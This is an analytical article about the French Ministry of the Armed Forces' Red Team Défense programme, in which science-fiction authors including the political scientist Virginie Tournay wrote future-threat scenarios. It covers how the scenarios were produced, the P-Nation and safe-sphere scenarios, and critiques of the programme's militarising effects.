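# Virginie Tournay and the Red Team Défense: writing science fiction to anticipate threats to France

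## Who Virginie Tournay is and how the army came to recruit novelists

Red Team Défense was a programme of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces in which science-fiction authors, scriptwriters, illustrators and designers imagined threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. The ministry decided to create it in 2019 and ended it in the summer of 2023. Each cycle of work, called a season, ended with the presentation of new scenarios. The ministry published some of these and kept the rest secret. Virginie Tournay, a political scientist and novelist, belonged to the group of authors, the Red Team proper, and has since described its work.

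Tournay is a research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and works at CEVIPOF, the political research centre of Sciences Po in Paris. *J’ai voulu pointer des contradictions morales en faisant parler les corps* (Tournay and Chaudet, 2025), an interview with the literary scholar Chloé Chaudet, gives the fullest account of Tournay's career. Tournay won a bronze medal for research on the sociology of institutions. Much of Tournay's other work has linked science and government, including past seats on the CNRS's operational ethics committee and the scientific committee of the national biotechnology council, and a current seat on the scientific committee of parliament's technology assessment office. Futuribles International, a Paris think-tank for foresight (the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions), also lists Tournay as a scientific adviser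 on its page *TOURNAY Virginie*.

Tournay has published two novels. The second, *Civilisation 0.0* (2019), is set in France in 2062, where an artificial intelligence regulates everyone's behaviour until it breaks down. The novel overlaps with her research. Its characters carry nano-objects in their bodies, and Tournay has studied how the arts make visible things too small to see, such as stem cells and nano-objects.

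### Why the ministry wanted science fiction

Red teaming began in armies and is now common in cybersecurity. *La Red Team Défense* (Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas, 2022) defines it as asking a third party to play an organisation's enemy, so that the organisation learns from the attack where it is weak. Three people who helped to run the French programme wrote the article, so it is best read as the organisers' case for it. The attacker usually probes something that already exists, such as a computer network, but the French writers had to play enemies who might exist in twenty or thirty years, against forces that nobody had yet built.

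The organisers justify that odd arrangement by pointing to how long a submarine takes to develop and how long it stays in service. A French submarine that carries nuclear missiles takes more than twenty years of industrial development, not counting the thinking beforehand, and then patrols for about thirty years. A vessel conceived in 2022 will therefore have to cope with the conflicts of the 2070s, and its designers must guess now what it will be for. On these figures, the programme's horizon of 2060 is a little short, since it would cover less than the first two decades of the submarine's service. A record of proceedings at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, contains a similar argument about the next aircraft carrier, that the armed forces have to think ahead to 2030 but also to the world in which they will operate after that.

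The ministry already drew on its own strategic research institute and outside think-tanks for foresight work, and one of its directorates coordinated the results. Roussié and colleagues criticise this work partly for its poor record. They cite a history of the US Army's forecasts since 1945, by the former colonel Michel Goya, as evidence that most such projections fail. They also blame anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgement close to its starting point. Officers start from their own experience, and many foresight methods give great weight to past events, so both are poorly suited to anticipating a sharp break. Science-fiction authors could start from a hypothesis that the institution considered unthinkable and work out the consequences. The organisers wanted to widen the range of futures under discussion, and say they were not trying to reduce uncertainty.

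That is a decent reason to try something new, but it is not evidence that novelists foresee threats better than officers do. A scenario without a probability attached cannot fail the way those American forecasts did.

### From 2019 to RADAR

The idea appeared in the ministry's policy document on defence innovation in the summer of 2019. The ministry's innovation agency, the Agence de l'innovation de défense (AID), then put out a call for tenders for an outside operator to run a team of foresight specialists and science-fiction authors. Theatrum Belli, a French military affairs site, reproduced the call in *Lancement de l’appel public à la concurrence*. Université Paris Sciences et Lettres (PSL) won the contract, recruited the authors and coordinated their work.

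Emmanuel Chiva, then director of the AID, had started the project and had to defend it inside the ministry. He recalls officials objecting that they were not there "to finance Mickeys", according to *Le programme Red Team de l’armée française, un pari sur la dysperformativité* (2025), a study by Michaud, who researches how institutions use science fiction.

The Red Team launched publicly on 4 December 2020, at an online edition of the ministry's innovation forum, with two demonstration scenarios that the organisers call season 0. Florence Parly, the minister, told the authors to astonish the armed forces and shake them out of their habits. Season 1 followed in 2021. The Red Team unveiled season 2 on 23 June 2022, according to the Ministère des Armées in *La Red Team dévoile ses nouveaux scénarios de menaces et de conflictualités* (2022). The last presentation took place at the Banque de France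 on 29 June 2023, according to the ministry's *Menaces du futur* (2023).

The ministry and PSL, which ran the Red Team, both date its start to 2019. Ifri (2023), the French institute of international relations, implies an earlier start when it mentions the creation of the AID in 2018 "and within it" the Red Team. The 2018 date most likely applies only to the agency.

The Ministère des Armées (2023) called this the end of an "exploratory phase" in its innovation document for 2023. The next year, the ministry announced a successor named RADAR in *Anticipation stratégique* (2024). The programme came from the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the procurement agency, which Chiva by then headed, and would build on the four seasons. It opened on 7 November 2024 with a day of workshops at the Maison de la Radio in Paris. The ministry invited students, company directors, engineers and people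 from the arts to work through a dystopian crisis called "France Fiction 2034", look for present weaknesses in it and propose remedies. RADAR's book *Menaces 2035* (2025) followed, covering dangers such as new bacteriological weapons and climate manipulation.

Authors, illustrators and scriptwriters still take part in RADAR, but they now share the work with military experts and civilian decision-makers, and they look only about ten years ahead, less far than before. It is unclear exactly how the two programmes relate. *Strategic agility*, a column by Chaker and Langlois-Berthelot about events of October 2025, refers to the Red Team in the present tense. It describes RADAR as a watch on scientific publications and patents, which checks whether the surprises that the fiction authors imagine are already emerging in laboratories. Ludovic Chaker is a director at the DGA, so this description deserves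 some weight, but it fits poorly with the ministry's announcement and with the notice to RADAR's own book, according to which RADAR takes over from the Red Team. The column also reports that the ecology ministry wants a "Green Team" modelled on the Red Team.

### How PSL chose the authors

Tournay found the opening through an advertisement on LinkedIn. The Connexion reported in *Sci-fi writers help French army imagine wars of future* that the programme chose ten members from more than 600 applicants.

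According to PSL, candidates needed a published work of science fiction and had to be willing to drop an idea if the group moved on. Tournay met the first requirement with *Civilisation 0.0*. PSL seems to have applied the first requirement loosely in other cases, since it introduces one member of the team, DOA, as a crime author and another, Jeanne Bregeon, as a designer. The second requirement is more unusual for novelists, who mostly decide alone what to keep in a book. Tournay similarly describes the work as a collective process, far from the habits of a writer who makes up a story alone.

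Michaud infers from the several hundred applications that French science fiction cannot be as anarchist as its reputation. The inference is shaky because nobody has published how many of the applicants were science-fiction authors. The Connexion says they came from the cultural, scientific and academic worlds. Chiva also recalls, contrary to Michaud's conclusion, that many of the authors he first met were hostile to the army or believed its job was to put down revolts.

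### What Tournay co-wrote

The ministry made eight scenarios public, two for each season. Tournay's name appears officially on four of them.

| Season | Presented | Public scenarios | Credit to Tournay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | December 2020 | *P-Nation*; *Barbaresques 3.0* | Tournay says "we" of *P-Nation* |
| 1 | 2021 | *Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold*; *The Sublime Porte Reopens* | PSL names Tournay in a group of eight |
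| 2 | June 2022 | *After the Carbon Night*; *An Ecosystem War* | PSL names Tournay in a group of five |
| 3 | June 2023 | *The Space Rush*; *Facing the Hydra* | PSL names no individual authors |

Université PSL's *Red Team Defense* credits both season 1 scenarios to DOA, Tournay, Bregeon, the novelists Laurent Genefort, Romain Lucazeau and Xavier Mauméjean, the comics scriptwriter Xavier Dorison and the comics artist François Schuiten. The scenarios were printed in one volume, Tournay, Genefort and Lucazeau's *Chronique d'une mort culturelle annoncée* (2021), whose full title combines the titles of the two. They are bound back to back, so the reader turns the book over to begin the second. The defence ministry's library catalogue lists Tournay first among the book's authors. It omits DOA, Dorison and Mauméjean and includes two others under the names Capitaine Numericus and Colonel Hermès.

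In *Imagining the wars of tomorrow*, Université PSL names Tournay again for season 2, with Schuiten, Lucazeau, Genefort and Saran Diakité Kaba. That announcement accompanied the second volume of *Ces guerres qui nous attendent* ("The wars that await us"), the trade edition of the scenarios, whose first volume had sold 27,000 copies. The library's records for *Ces guerres qui nous attendent. Saison 2* (2023) and *Saison 3* (2024) list only the collective, Red Team Défense, as author. In *A Final Season for Red Team Defense*, Université PSL thanks several laboratories but does not name the writers. Tournay evidently had some part in that season too, because Michaud quotes Tournay comparing the coming space economy to a Far West without a sheriff.

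None of this lets a reader attribute a passage, or even an idea, to one person. Being listed first in a catalogue entry does not show who wrote what, and Tournay says "we" when talking about the scenarios. Because the scenarios are the group's work, the interviews and the novel are better sources for what Tournay thinks.

### The objection to writing for the army

The best-known protest came from La Volte, a science-fiction publisher associated with the novelist Alain Damasio. According to Michaud, La Volte regretted that the army was using the genre at all, and held that imagination would do more good if people used it to look for solutions to social and environmental problems.

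Michaud grants that La Volte's complaint makes some sense, but attributes it to an antimilitarist and anticapitalist view of the world. That may be an accurate description of La Volte, but it does not answer the complaint. Michaud also argues, more convincingly, that recent wars have reminded states that they need strong armies, and that an army that has thought about strange dangers is better prepared to meet them. The organisers might add that environmental damage runs through everything the Red Team wrote. La Volte could easily reply that climate refugees are among the attackers in *P-Nation*, and that working out how a navy should meet them is different from working out how they might keep their homes.

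Michaud also worries that the army could turn the scenarios against the population it protects, for example by deciding to implant chips in everyone, as governments do in *P-Nation*. A researcher who examined the project for the journal *Security Dialogue* shares some of this unease. Writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the researcher called the project fascinating at first but more concerning on a closer look, because of its possible effects on democracy and on relations between soldiers and civilians. The researcher also found critical debate "completely absent" in France and abroad. La Volte's protest shows that this is an overstatement, though perhaps a small one.

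As a research director at the CNRS, Tournay is a civil servant, and answers the objection by arguing that work of this kind is public service for a civil servant. That is enough to explain why Tournay could accept, but it doesn't address La Volte's question of what imagination should be used for. Tournay also concedes that authors who live by their books risk more by joining, and some of them use pen names. The Connexion could name only seven of the ten members because the other three had chosen to stay anonymous. Fear of what readers and publishers would think is one likely reason, although people about to write secret scenarios for a defence ministry may have had others.

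## How a scenario was written, checked and handed over

The programme divided the work among teams named after colours. The Red Team wrote the scenarios and could consult a Purple Team of scientific and military experts. The Blue Team received the stories and drew lessons from them. Its members came from the general staff, the procurement agency (DGA) and the ministry's directorate for international relations and strategy. PSL coordinated the work as the Black Team. *Imaginer au-delà de l'imaginaire*, by the Ifri researchers Fayet and Férey (2023), also mentions a White Team, which served as a scientific advisory committee.

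In the interview with Chaudet, Tournay calls the authors' work a "double co-construction". The authors built each story together, and also with outside experts and soldiers, by testing their drafts against what those people knew.

*P-Nation*, one of the two demonstration scenarios of December 2020, is the easiest to trace through the procedure because Tournay names the kinds of expert who helped with it. She describes the other steps only for the programme in general. Season 0 also served to work out the method, so *P-Nation* may have followed some steps more loosely than later scenarios did.

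### The story of P-Nation

Roussié and colleagues give the fullest summary. In the 2030s ecological disasters multiply, the continents turn to desert, and millions of climate refugees arrive in countries whose own coasts are eroding. Governments that want to keep some control over their citizens decide to implant chips in them. People who refuse, the *sans-puces* or "chipless", join the refugees whom states have driven out to sea. Together they organise floating shantytowns, which gradually become the first nation without a territory.

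This pirate nation attacks industrial sites, steals by computer and raids the land for what its floating cities need to survive. According to The Connexion, the pirates also plan to invade a South American country and take over its space and industrial centres. France launches its rockets from French Guiana, which is also in South America, and this may be why the writers thought of it.

### From a question to a sketch

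Every scenario started from a "what if" question. One of Tournay's examples is what would happen if all digital infrastructure collapsed. For *P-Nation* the question must have been something like what would happen if people who had lost their country to the sea founded a new one on it. Tournay distinguishes this from extrapolation. Extrapolating from today's refugee numbers would probably lead to a scenario with more camps and more crowded boats, rather than one where refugees have a state, an economy and a reason to fight.

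The Red Team proposed four themes, and the armed forces, the DGA and the strategy directorate picked two. For season 1 they picked "massive asymmetry" and "a world of decoys". Chiva explained this system at a hearing included in the Assemblée nationale's *Mission d'information de la conférence des présidents sur la résilience nationale* (2021).

Officials could leave out the two themes they least wanted to hear about, which is a little awkward for a programme meant to confront the ministry with things it considered unthinkable. But all four themes came from the authors, so the ministry could not add any of its own.

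Once they had a theme, the writers brainstormed and produced first sketches of a world, which Tournay calls embryos of scenarios. In *Quand l'armure ne fait pas le soldat*, Minvielle and Wathelet (2023) describe one way the team tried to avoid clichés at this stage. Both took part in the programme and work in design fiction, which means making objects and images from an imagined future so that people can discuss it. The team analysed tens of thousands of existing images on one theme, worked out which visions were "orthodox", and then looked for alternatives. The writers also brought in books and other sources that the rest of the team did not know, some in languages other than French or English.

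Novelists, comics artists and designers will not always agree on which sketch to develop, which is presumably why PSL wanted authors who could drop an idea. For *P-Nation*, the hardest thing to settle was probably whether the invented society was coherent, and in particular why climate refugees and people who object to a chip would accept the same leaders. The ministry had hired the group for its odd ideas, but a group that looks for a version everyone can accept may drop the oddest one.

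### Trying the sketch on soldiers

The authors then tested their sketches on military staff. Chiva told the deputies that the Blue Team was in constant contact with the Red Team, to steer it towards subjects of interest and keep its thinking realistic. He added that the Blue Team was not there to control or censor the authors.

That may well be true, but authors could still have censored themselves. An author who sees an officer lose interest in an idea may drop it without being asked. The risk is probably greater for politically awkward ideas than for technically strange ones, since everybody in the room expected strange technology. *P-Nation* is somewhat reassuring, because its chipless rebels exist only after governments, presumably including France's allies and perhaps France, have imposed an implant on their own populations. Authors anxious to please a defence ministry could easily have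 given the enemy an origin that reflected better on governments.

### What the experts contributed

PSL supplied the academic experts. For *P-Nation*, Tournay says, these included specialists in fish farming, small nuclear reactors and the history of piracy. The floating population feeds itself by fish farming and gets its energy from the reactors. Tournay does not say what the historians of piracy contributed, but presumably they explained how people living outside any state have organised themselves at sea, shared what they took and chosen whom to attack.

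The answers to such questions affect the plot as well as the setting. If floating cities could produce everything they needed, the P-Nation would have much less reason to raid anyone. If they could produce almost nothing, the population would starve or surrender before it became a nation. The story needs a middle case in which the cities survive but still depend on wealth from the land, as the summary by Roussié and colleagues describes. A reactor would settle some questions but raise others, such as who would supply stateless people with the reactor and its fuel.

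The organisers had a practical reason to care about such details. Roussié and colleagues argue that readers of an implausible scenario spend the whole discussion on whether it could happen and never discuss what to do about it. Jean-Baptiste Colas of the AID, who co-wrote that article, makes the same point in *Entre virtuel et réel*, a 2022 issue of the French army's journal *Inflexions*. Tournay says the team tried to stay within a "cone of plausibility", the range of futures that science does not rule out, though often at its very edge.

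Roussié and colleagues admit that a setting as late as 2060 makes a story less credible, but they think it also allows a more original vision, and that precise detail about the nearer years keeps the story coherent. *P-Nation* seems to work this way. Fish farms and implantable chips already exist, so the reader only has to accept that they end up in a very strange place.

Doing this step well carries a danger. Université PSL published its season 2 scenario about weaponised ecosystems with comments by its own scientists, among them the biologist Terence Strick, who wrote of a "historic war" against viruses. Sangar (2025), a political scientist at Sciences Po Lille, objects in the *Security Dialogue* article *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* that presenting the stories as credible and scientific gives them an aura of authority. The objection is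 fair as far as the expertise goes. A specialist in fish farming can vouch for the fish farm, but nobody has the expertise to vouch for the nation, and a reader impressed by the fish farm may not notice the difference.

### Visits to military units, and why Tournay prefers stories

The ministry and the AID also organised "learning expeditions", which were visits to various military units. According to Roussié and colleagues, none of the authors had military experience. Tournay says the visits let them understand what soldiers live through and the spirit in which they commit themselves in the field.

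Tournay considers this experience fundamental to producing stories and not reports. Tournay wanted the authors to "make bodies speak", meaning to treat motives, emotions, physical limits and the effort to go beyond them as factors in a conflict. A report on a floating enemy would list its boats, numbers and probable targets. That list would leave out that some sailors in a boarding party might hesitate to force their way through a floating shantytown full of families, and that the defenders might count on this hesitation.

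The argument is good, but it has a limitation that Tournay does not discuss. Visits to French units teach an author how French soldiers feel, but the Red Team's main job was to play the enemy, and its authors could not visit the P-Nation. They had to work out the pirates' motives from historical analogy and their own imagination. Novelists have the most practice at this kind of work, but mistakes in it are also the hardest to catch.

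### Text, images and short videos

The team turned its finished worlds into text, illustrations, objects and short videos. Tournay says this forced the writers to deal with images and designers' methods, and she counts it as part of the authors' collaboration with one another. Roussié and colleagues say that such artefacts make key points of a scenario vivid and make readers more willing to accept the scenario.

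Video was the main format, according to Minvielle and Wathelet. Each season had a summary of a few minutes for each story and shorter pieces on particular details. For *P-Nation* the team also wrote a fictional anthropologist's report explaining how the enemy's society and politics worked and what it was fighting for. In a fake interview, a pirate chief, Alia N'Saadi, explains her anger at France. Minvielle and Wathelet discuss the interview together with *P-Nation*, but their caption assigns it to *Barbaresques 3.0*, the other season 0 scenario. The team wanted both the report and the interview to make the audience feel some empathy with the enemy. Officers who understand why the pirates hate France can better guess what they will do next.

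Minvielle and Wathelet found it very hard to satisfy two audiences with the same material. Readers of literary science fiction missed the genre's touch of madness, while people in the ministry who expected ordinary foresight were surprised by how radical the assumptions were. Minvielle and Wathelet quote an Amazon customer who gave up on the first published volume, complaining of its dry style and invented countries. Fayet and Férey make a related criticism from the military side. They think the lack of real, named adversaries in the public scenarios takes the ideas out of context and may discourage the ministry from using them.

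The pictures could also make a scenario more conventional. Minvielle and Wathelet compare the soldiers' suits in three scenarios. The *P-Nation* fighter wears loosely assembled gear in the style of a rebellion after a collapse, and the design mostly suggests instant communication within a group. For the season 2 scenario about energy, the team designed a much more finished suit, the "Enskin", which captures heat, movement and shocks from the wearer's body and stores them as energy. Because the suit mattered to the plot, it had to convince a military audience, so the designers based it on technology already in development. Minvielle and Wathelet concede that the result can look more conformist. The team's most important object was therefore its least surprising, which is perhaps the clearest case of the procedure working against its own aim.

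Accounts differ on how long a season took, probably because they count different things. Tournay says about six months, and Minvielle and Wathelet say about a year. Université PSL's *Red Team Defense announces Season 2 scenarios* describes season 2 as the result of more than a year's work. The Red Team presented season 1 in July 2021 and season 2 in June 2022, so if season 2 took more than a year, work on it must have started before season 1 was presented. In early October 2021, Chiva told the deputies that the ministry had yet to select the next, classified themes. If the public scenarios followed the same calendar, the writers had less than nine months between the choice of themes and the presentation, which is closer to Tournay's figure than to PSL's.

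### The handover

The authors' part ended there. According to Minvielle and Wathelet, the ministry then had to work out what it could learn from the imagined conflicts and prepare changes in equipment and doctrine. This division of labour could help, because authors who also had to propose a defence would be tempted to invent threats that could be countered.

However, the Blue Team, which proposes responses to the scenarios, was also in constant contact with the authors, according to Chiva. Keeping the authors out of the analysis spared them from having to solve the problem, but it did less to keep them from wanting to please the analysts.

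The Blue Team worked backwards from a threat set as late as 2060 to about 2030, and asked which studies or projects the ministry would have to start now to avoid being surprised. It worked with the general staff and the DGA's architects, the engineers who plan future equipment. Its conclusions are secret, but for *P-Nation*, one question would be how to deter an enemy that has no territory to threaten and whose bases are also its people's homes.

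Some of the stories are secret. Chiva said that in the round after season 1, authors with security clearance would work on classified themes and present the results to the minister, who would decide whether to declassify them. According to Minvielle and Wathelet, the public gets a reworked version. Outsiders who judge the programme by its books and videos therefore cannot tell how much these differ from the originals.

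### The uses that officials report

Most public information about the results comes from the AID, which steered the programme and had an interest in its success. The most specific claims come from Colas, who says that the scenarios led to changes in the close protection of the next aircraft carrier and prompted reflection on the forces' use of fuel, and that President Emmanuel Macron has read them.

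The claim about the carrier is the most impressive of these, because somebody with access to the plans could confirm a change to a ship's defences. No outside researcher appears to have done so. The claim about fuel is weaker even if it is accurate. According to Roussié and colleagues, Florence Parly presented a new energy strategy to reduce the ministry's dependence on oil products in about September 2020, before the Red Team had shown anyone its first scenario. The stories may have sharpened the ministry's thinking about fuel, but they did not start it. The president's reading of a scenario is a sign of interest, but it isn't evidence of what the forces did with it.

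Other official statements are vaguer. Chiva told the deputies that the AID was funding a study in 2021 to respond to a threat from a classified scenario. A year later, Colas wrote in Inflexions that some projects were under way but had to stay secret to avoid revealing French weaknesses. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means that only the people who ran the programme can show that it worked.

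Even full access might not settle the matter. Michaud calls the stories "dysperformative", meaning they are supposed to provoke action that stops them from coming true. If no pirate nation ever appears, it may be because the navy's preparations discouraged it, or because none would have appeared anyway.

Fayet and Férey come closest to an outside check, although they too relied partly on interviews inside the ministry. They report that its foresight specialists widely credited the Red Team with opening the minds of the hierarchy and prodding officials about neglected subjects such as the environment and cognitive warfare, the attempt to influence how an enemy thinks. They also call the programme a marketing tool. They found that by March 2023 the scenarios had not yet spread through the whole ministry. Some officials thought 2040 to 2060 was too far away and could not see how the present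 would lead there. Fayet and Férey do not mention any change to the aircraft carrier.

They put the budget at more than 2 million euros, citing a February 2021 article by the journalist Philippe Chapleau. That was two months after the public launch, so the final cost may have been different. The sum is small by the ministry's standards, and one real improvement to an aircraft carrier would easily justify it. Chiva expected the AID's budget to reach 1 billion euros in 2022, so the Red Team's whole budget would be about 0.2 per cent of the agency's budget for that year.

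Chiva promised the deputies that the ministry would evaluate the programme's effects after the third season. RADAR has a shorter horizon, close to the ten to fifteen years that Fayet and Férey had found neglected.

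## A worked example: the scenario of communities that choose their own reality

*Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold*, presented by the Red Team in July 2021, imagines a Europe where neighbours no longer perceive the same world and the army has to evacuate some of them. Université PSL labels it the "ruse" scenario, so it probably came out of the theme "a world of decoys". Tournay, who co-wrote it, has explained the idea behind it. An army analyst later based proposals on it, and a political scientist used it as the main example in an argument against the whole programme.

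### From community networks to a contested evacuation

The booklet by Tournay and colleagues includes a chronology from 2020 to 2050. Micheletti (2022) gives the fullest summary of the plot in *Le renseignement d’intérêt militaire dans les safe spheres*, a research note for the French army's doctrine centre that does not represent the army's official position.

In the 2020s people start to join community networks built around a profession, a religion, a shared passion or a neighbourhood. By 2033, according to Michaud, there are nearly 2,000 of them. The networks give rise to safe spheres, virtual communities whose members see only the reality they have chosen. Members wear augmented-reality glasses, earpieces or chips under the skin that add things to what they perceive or remove them. Some spheres turn the world into a game, while others add sacred elements or delete whatever might offend.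 By 2040, 90 per cent of Europeans belong to a sphere, and they no longer share a common reality.

In Micheletti's version, a biological attack hits Grande-City, an invented city already damaged by a once-in-a-century flood, on 12 October 2045. Université PSL's synopsis refers to the threat of an attack and to "potentially infected" civilians, so it is less clear how much of the danger is real. The inhabitants could hardly tell for themselves, because rival spheres spread garbled information and attack people's reputations, and much of the population cannot "hear" what officials tell it.

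Within hours the French army launches Operation Omanyd to bring French nationals home. Between 14 and 20 October it sets up six evacuation points outside the city, but many of the French nationals object to the conditions or distrust the soldiers. Ferries then take the evacuees to Voude, another invented place, where people in boats from the mainland try to keep them out because they fear contagion. The evacuees reach France in November under a strict protocol.

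The soldiers have trouble knowing what is in front of them. Extremist groups use holograms, sensory decoys, hacked communications and small zones without signal. The soldiers cannot enter the hostile spheres. They work inside their own military sphere, which the army can split into smaller groups to limit the damage from hacking, and follow the other spheres from outside on a moving digital map that shows where users are and how data and rumours circulate.

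The least convincing step in the scenario is the one in 2040. Even if 90 per cent of people belong to spheres, they could still share a reality. Most spheres in the story exist for business, play or education, and people could spend the morning in a game and still agree on basic facts. What happens to the boats at Voude doesn't depend on the technology, since people who fear an epidemic may turn refugees away without special glasses.

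The spheres make the evacuation itself harder because an official cannot reach people whose earpieces remove his voice. Without the earpieces, even a crowd that distrusts him could hear him over a loudspeaker, and some of its members might change their minds.

### Tournay's explanation

In the interview with Chaudet, Tournay says the question behind such a story is what would happen collectively if everyone could alter their perception of reality as they wished. In June 2023, she told France 24 that the scenario was a much more extreme form of present-day fake news, in which what exists for a person depends on their preferences as well as on falsehoods. She gave the example of vegans who no longer see butchers' shops.

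The example of the vegan is a good one because it shows how filtering differs from misinformation. If someone spreads a false report that a butcher's shop has closed, anyone can disprove it by walking there. But a vegan who has filtered the shop out has not been told anything false, so a fact-checker has nothing to correct. Filtering out butchers does little harm, but filtering out everything unpleasant is dangerous because it can hide a flood warning.

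The Connexion's *French sci fi writers imagine future wars so the army can prepare* gives a slightly different origin, that information overload drives people to live more and more in a "safe space". The two explanations are compatible, because people with too much information need a filter and will probably set it to suit themselves.

Tournay's novel *Civilisation 0.0* suggests why so many people would accept a safe sphere. In the interview, she asks whether someone newly diagnosed with cancer would refuse a free chip that continuously adjusted their treatment just because a digital giant offered it. She thinks people care more about what a service does for their bodies than about who controls their data. A safe sphere offers comfort rather than health, but the trade-off is similar.

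The novel and the scenario also raise nearly the same question, which is the clearest overlap between the group's story and Tournay's own work. Micheletti ends the summary by asking how people can recover a sense of the general interest and of a collective destiny. Tournay says the novel is about what a political system must preserve so that citizens still want to share a common destiny. This does not prove that the question was hers, because French politicians use such phrases constantly and eight people wrote the scenario.

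### The soldier's testimony

The team also made a film in which a soldier back from the mission talks about it. Roussié and colleagues say that her words and gestures convey the distress of working in a place overloaded with information. Corpses and advertisements for a holiday paradise appear in the same field of vision.

The organisers meant the film to illustrate some of the consequences of cognitive warfare. It also does what Tournay wanted when she spoke of making bodies speak, by showing how the evacuation harmed one of the people who carried it out. The chronology gives the evacuation's dates and assembly points, and from that account one could read the operation as a qualified success, since the evacuees reach France.

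The holiday advertisement is the best detail. An enemy could have put it there, but more likely some company's system kept showing it to whoever was looking. If so, part of what hurts the soldier is ordinary advertising that nobody thought to switch off. That would be harder for an army to plan against than a hostile hologram, because there is no attacker to find.

Micheletti warns that the overload could paralyse a soldier who collects intelligence. But her remedies mostly concern collecting and processing data. They include drones and robots with sensors, miniature sensors that soldiers would carry to pick up signals from nearby devices, and local data stores that could process information close to the fighting. These might well help an analyst tell true information from decoys, though they would do little for the soldier in the film, who already has too much in front of her eyes.

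### How new the idea was

Michaud finds that most of the technologies in the public scenarios had already appeared in popular fiction. In Michaud's view, the safe spheres strongly recall the metaverse of Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), and the Red Team's devices have roots in 1980s cyberpunk, such as William Gibson's *Neuromancer*.

The comparison with Stephenson fits the equipment better than what it does. His metaverse is a single virtual place where people who put on goggles can meet, whereas safe spheres alter the street outside and separate people who are standing next to each other. A closer precedent is China Miéville's *The City & the City* (2009), in which two cities occupy the same ground and their citizens learn from childhood to "unsee" each other's buildings and inhabitants. Much the same happens in Tournay's butcher's shop, but with glasses. Michaud's conclusion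 therefore holds even though Stephenson's metaverse is not the best example, and the central idea was not new in 2021.

Reusing a familiar device matters less here than it would in a novel. The Red Team was trying to surprise officers, most of whom had presumably not read Miéville, and Minvielle and Wathelet say openly that the team consumed existing fiction as much as it produced its own. A preliminary study by Anaïs Mounereau, a master's student, suggested that whether an image from fiction engages people depends on how often similar images have appeared before. That would explain why a recycled device could work well in a briefing, but Mounereau looked mainly at images of nature, so the study is thin support for a story about augmented reality.

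Michaud accepts that the authors adapted what they borrowed to military problems. In this scenario, they put people with incompatible realities into an emergency and gave soldiers six days to move them. Micheletti's note suggests that this got somebody in the army thinking, which was the programme's aim.

### Sangar's political objection

Sangar (2025), in *How military forecasting projects can promote exceptionalist militarism*, objects to the politics of the programme. He uses "exceptionalist militarism" to mean that armed forces justify an extraordinary growth in their influence by presenting themselves as uniquely able to deal with existential threats. He explained the article's reasoning to general readers in a post for the Peace Research Institute Oslo in November 2025.

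In the scenario, safe spheres erode social cohesion, civilian institutions are powerless to act, and the army steps in as the last bastion of stability. Sangar reads this as a message that, now as well as in the future, civilians can't handle such dangers and only the army can hold the country together. A public that absorbs this message may become more willing to let the army take on responsibilities beyond its constitutional limits.

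Sangar then argues that France is a bad place to spread such a message. The country has kept its army under firm civilian control since the failed coup at the end of the Algerian War, but he sees that control coming under strain. General Pierre de Villiers resigned in 2017 after a public dispute with President Macron over the defence budget. In 2021 retired generals signed an open letter warning of "civilizational collapse" and the fragmentation of the nation. Finally, he points out that the scenarios reached a wide audience through a bestselling book and often glowing coverage in the major media.

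This evidence is uneven. A general who resigns after losing an argument with the president is arguably a sign that civilian control works. The letter is more relevant, because it warns of a fragmenting nation, which is close to the scenario's theme of a fragmenting reality. But it came out in April 2021, when the authors must have been well into their work, so it is better evidence of the mood in which readers met the story than of why anyone wrote it. Sales and good reviews show that many people came across the scenarios, but the post offers no evidence that anyone came away wanting a more powerful army.

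Sangar also makes the ending sound more conclusive than it is. He writes that the army dismantles the spheres, "restoring a unified sense of reality" and a politically unified nation-state. In Micheletti's summary, a second operation, "Sécuriser le Réel" ("Securing the Real"), begins in 2047 under a European Union mandate. In 2050 the most virulent spheres are still active and will take several more years to shut down. A common reality has not been restored, and the summary ends with the question of how it could be. The failed government in the story is not obviously France's either, since French citizens have to be repatriated from Grande-City.

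On other points the scenario supports Sangar. Université PSL describes a government crumbling in the face of the spheres, and says that the army is asked to assist "the previous authorities", which implies that they no longer govern. The army acts at the request of others and under a mandate from the Union, so it does not seize power. But its task is to reduce the influence that certain communities have over what people perceive, which is a remarkable thing to ask of soldiers. Sangar's worry would be stronger if it were that a democracy can give its army too much power through entirely proper channels.

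Micheletti's note is better evidence for that worry than the newspaper reviews are. She considers infiltrating hostile spheres with avatars controlled by undercover agents, and destroying spheres through combined physical, cyber and influence operations. One of her models is Gladio, the clandestine network in Cold War Italy whose exposure in 1990 caused a political scandal. She warns that the same technologies strengthen authoritarian governments, and she asks which state's laws would apply where the networks are installed, but she does not discuss what would entitle an army to spy on mostly civilian communities. The note is one analyst's unofficial work, not policy, but it shows how easily a reader inside the army can get from the story to the kind of role Sangar fears.

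*The Seers and the Guards* (2026), a later conference paper critiquing French and American military fictions, draws on more fieldwork, with 18 interviews and observation of public events that the French military organised. It treats such works as a form of security expertise rather than mere propaganda, but finds in them a consistent distrust of the public and of politics. The safe-sphere story fits that description rather well, since its civilians are mostly people who will not listen.

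Neither Tournay nor the organisers appear to have replied to Sangar. Tournay made her remarks about fake news in 2023, before Sangar's article came out, and the October 2025 interview does not mention him.

### What the programme's purpose explains

The programme's stated purpose answers part of the objection. Université PSL says that the scenarios should anticipate technological, economic, social and environmental risks that could lead to conflict. The exercise assumes that the police, the health service and the broadcasters of Grande-City fail to cope, because otherwise the army would have no mission and nothing to learn.

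The scenario does not glorify the army either. Michaud quotes Minvielle describing the task as imagining scenarios in which French forces lose. Operation Omanyd meets resistance at both ends of the journey, which would make it a poor advertisement for the army as a saviour. Sangar expects the films to make people trust the army too much, but Michaud fears that frightened viewers will accuse it of exaggerating dangers to justify itself and raise its budget. Neither has tested how viewers responded.

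The purpose does not explain why the ministry published the stories, since officers can learn about their weaknesses from a classified scenario. According to Michaud, the army released some of the stories to win the public over to this unusual kind of foresight, and Minvielle said that publication was also meant to create expectations among the public. Both are attempts to persuade. Persuading people that science fiction is useful to an army is very different from persuading them that the army should police reality, but a reader who buys the book gets both ideas together.

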